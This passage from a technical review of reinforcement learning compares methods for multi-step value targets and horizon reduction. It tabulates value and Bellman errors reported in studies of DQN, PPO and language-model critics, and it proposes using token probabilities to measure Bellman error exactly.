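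*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* extends a target past a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives, which is meant to keep bad recorded actions out of longer targets. On six groups of robot tasks, its average success rate was 74 percent, compared with 49 percent for the best method with fixed-length targets. 77 percent of its targets still covered only one step, so the gain came from choosing the right targets to extend. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and adds a penalty when they conflict with the rewards recorded over several steps. The true value function meets this condition, so the penalty has an effect only while the critic is wrong.

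Some agents generate their own practice runs with a learned model of the environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) finds that when these runs are short, the critic's estimate at the cut-off point often causes most of the overestimation. With γ = 0.99, 95 percent of the error in that estimate carries back to the start of a 5-step run, compared with less than 1 percent for a 500-step run. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that shortening the horizon can permanently discard information about delayed consequences.

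### Several solutions or imperfect learning

The table shows which of the main comparisons also reported something close to a Bellman error.

| Study | Agent | Source of true values | Value error | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Hasselt and colleagues | DQN on 49 Atari games | Returns of the best policy | Too high in every game | Not reported |
| Ilyas and colleagues | PPO and TRPO on MuJoCo robots | Returns from new states | About 50 percent | Small error against a multi-step target |
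| Kazemnejad and colleagues | PPO on mathematics problems | 256 continuations per step | More than 0.05 for at least a third of estimates | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | PPO on mathematics problems | Repeated continuations | Sharp changes within responses missed | Not reported |
| *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* | One-step DQN on the combination lock | Exact calculation | Much larger than with 64-step targets | Similar with both targets |

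In each case the complete equation has only one bounded solution. Discounting ensures this for the games and robots, and the length limit ensures it for text. In the lock, every extra step has a reward of −1, so every loop lowers the total reward. These agents therefore did not learn spurious solutions like the tangent lines in the growth model.

Agents with wrong value estimates may have found one of the many functions that satisfy the Bellman equation on incomplete data, as the missing-data theorem allows, or they may have stopped training before satisfying it even on that data. No study separates these explanations in a full-scale agent, though some results narrow the choice. The lock's data include every state and action, so its errors must come from optimization or the limits of the network. The flat critics of Li and colleagues learned from complete outcomes, so bootstrapping can't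 have caused their errors. In DQN, taking the maximum over actions turns errors from any source into overestimates, and the measurements don't show what caused those errors.

Language models would allow a cleaner test. The model gives the probability of every possible next token, so a researcher could compute the Bellman error at a partial text exactly by averaging the critic's values over those tokens. Sampling continuations of the same text would let the researcher estimate the value error. Measuring both would show at which tokens the value error arises, and comparing training texts with new ones would show how much of it comes from poor generalization.
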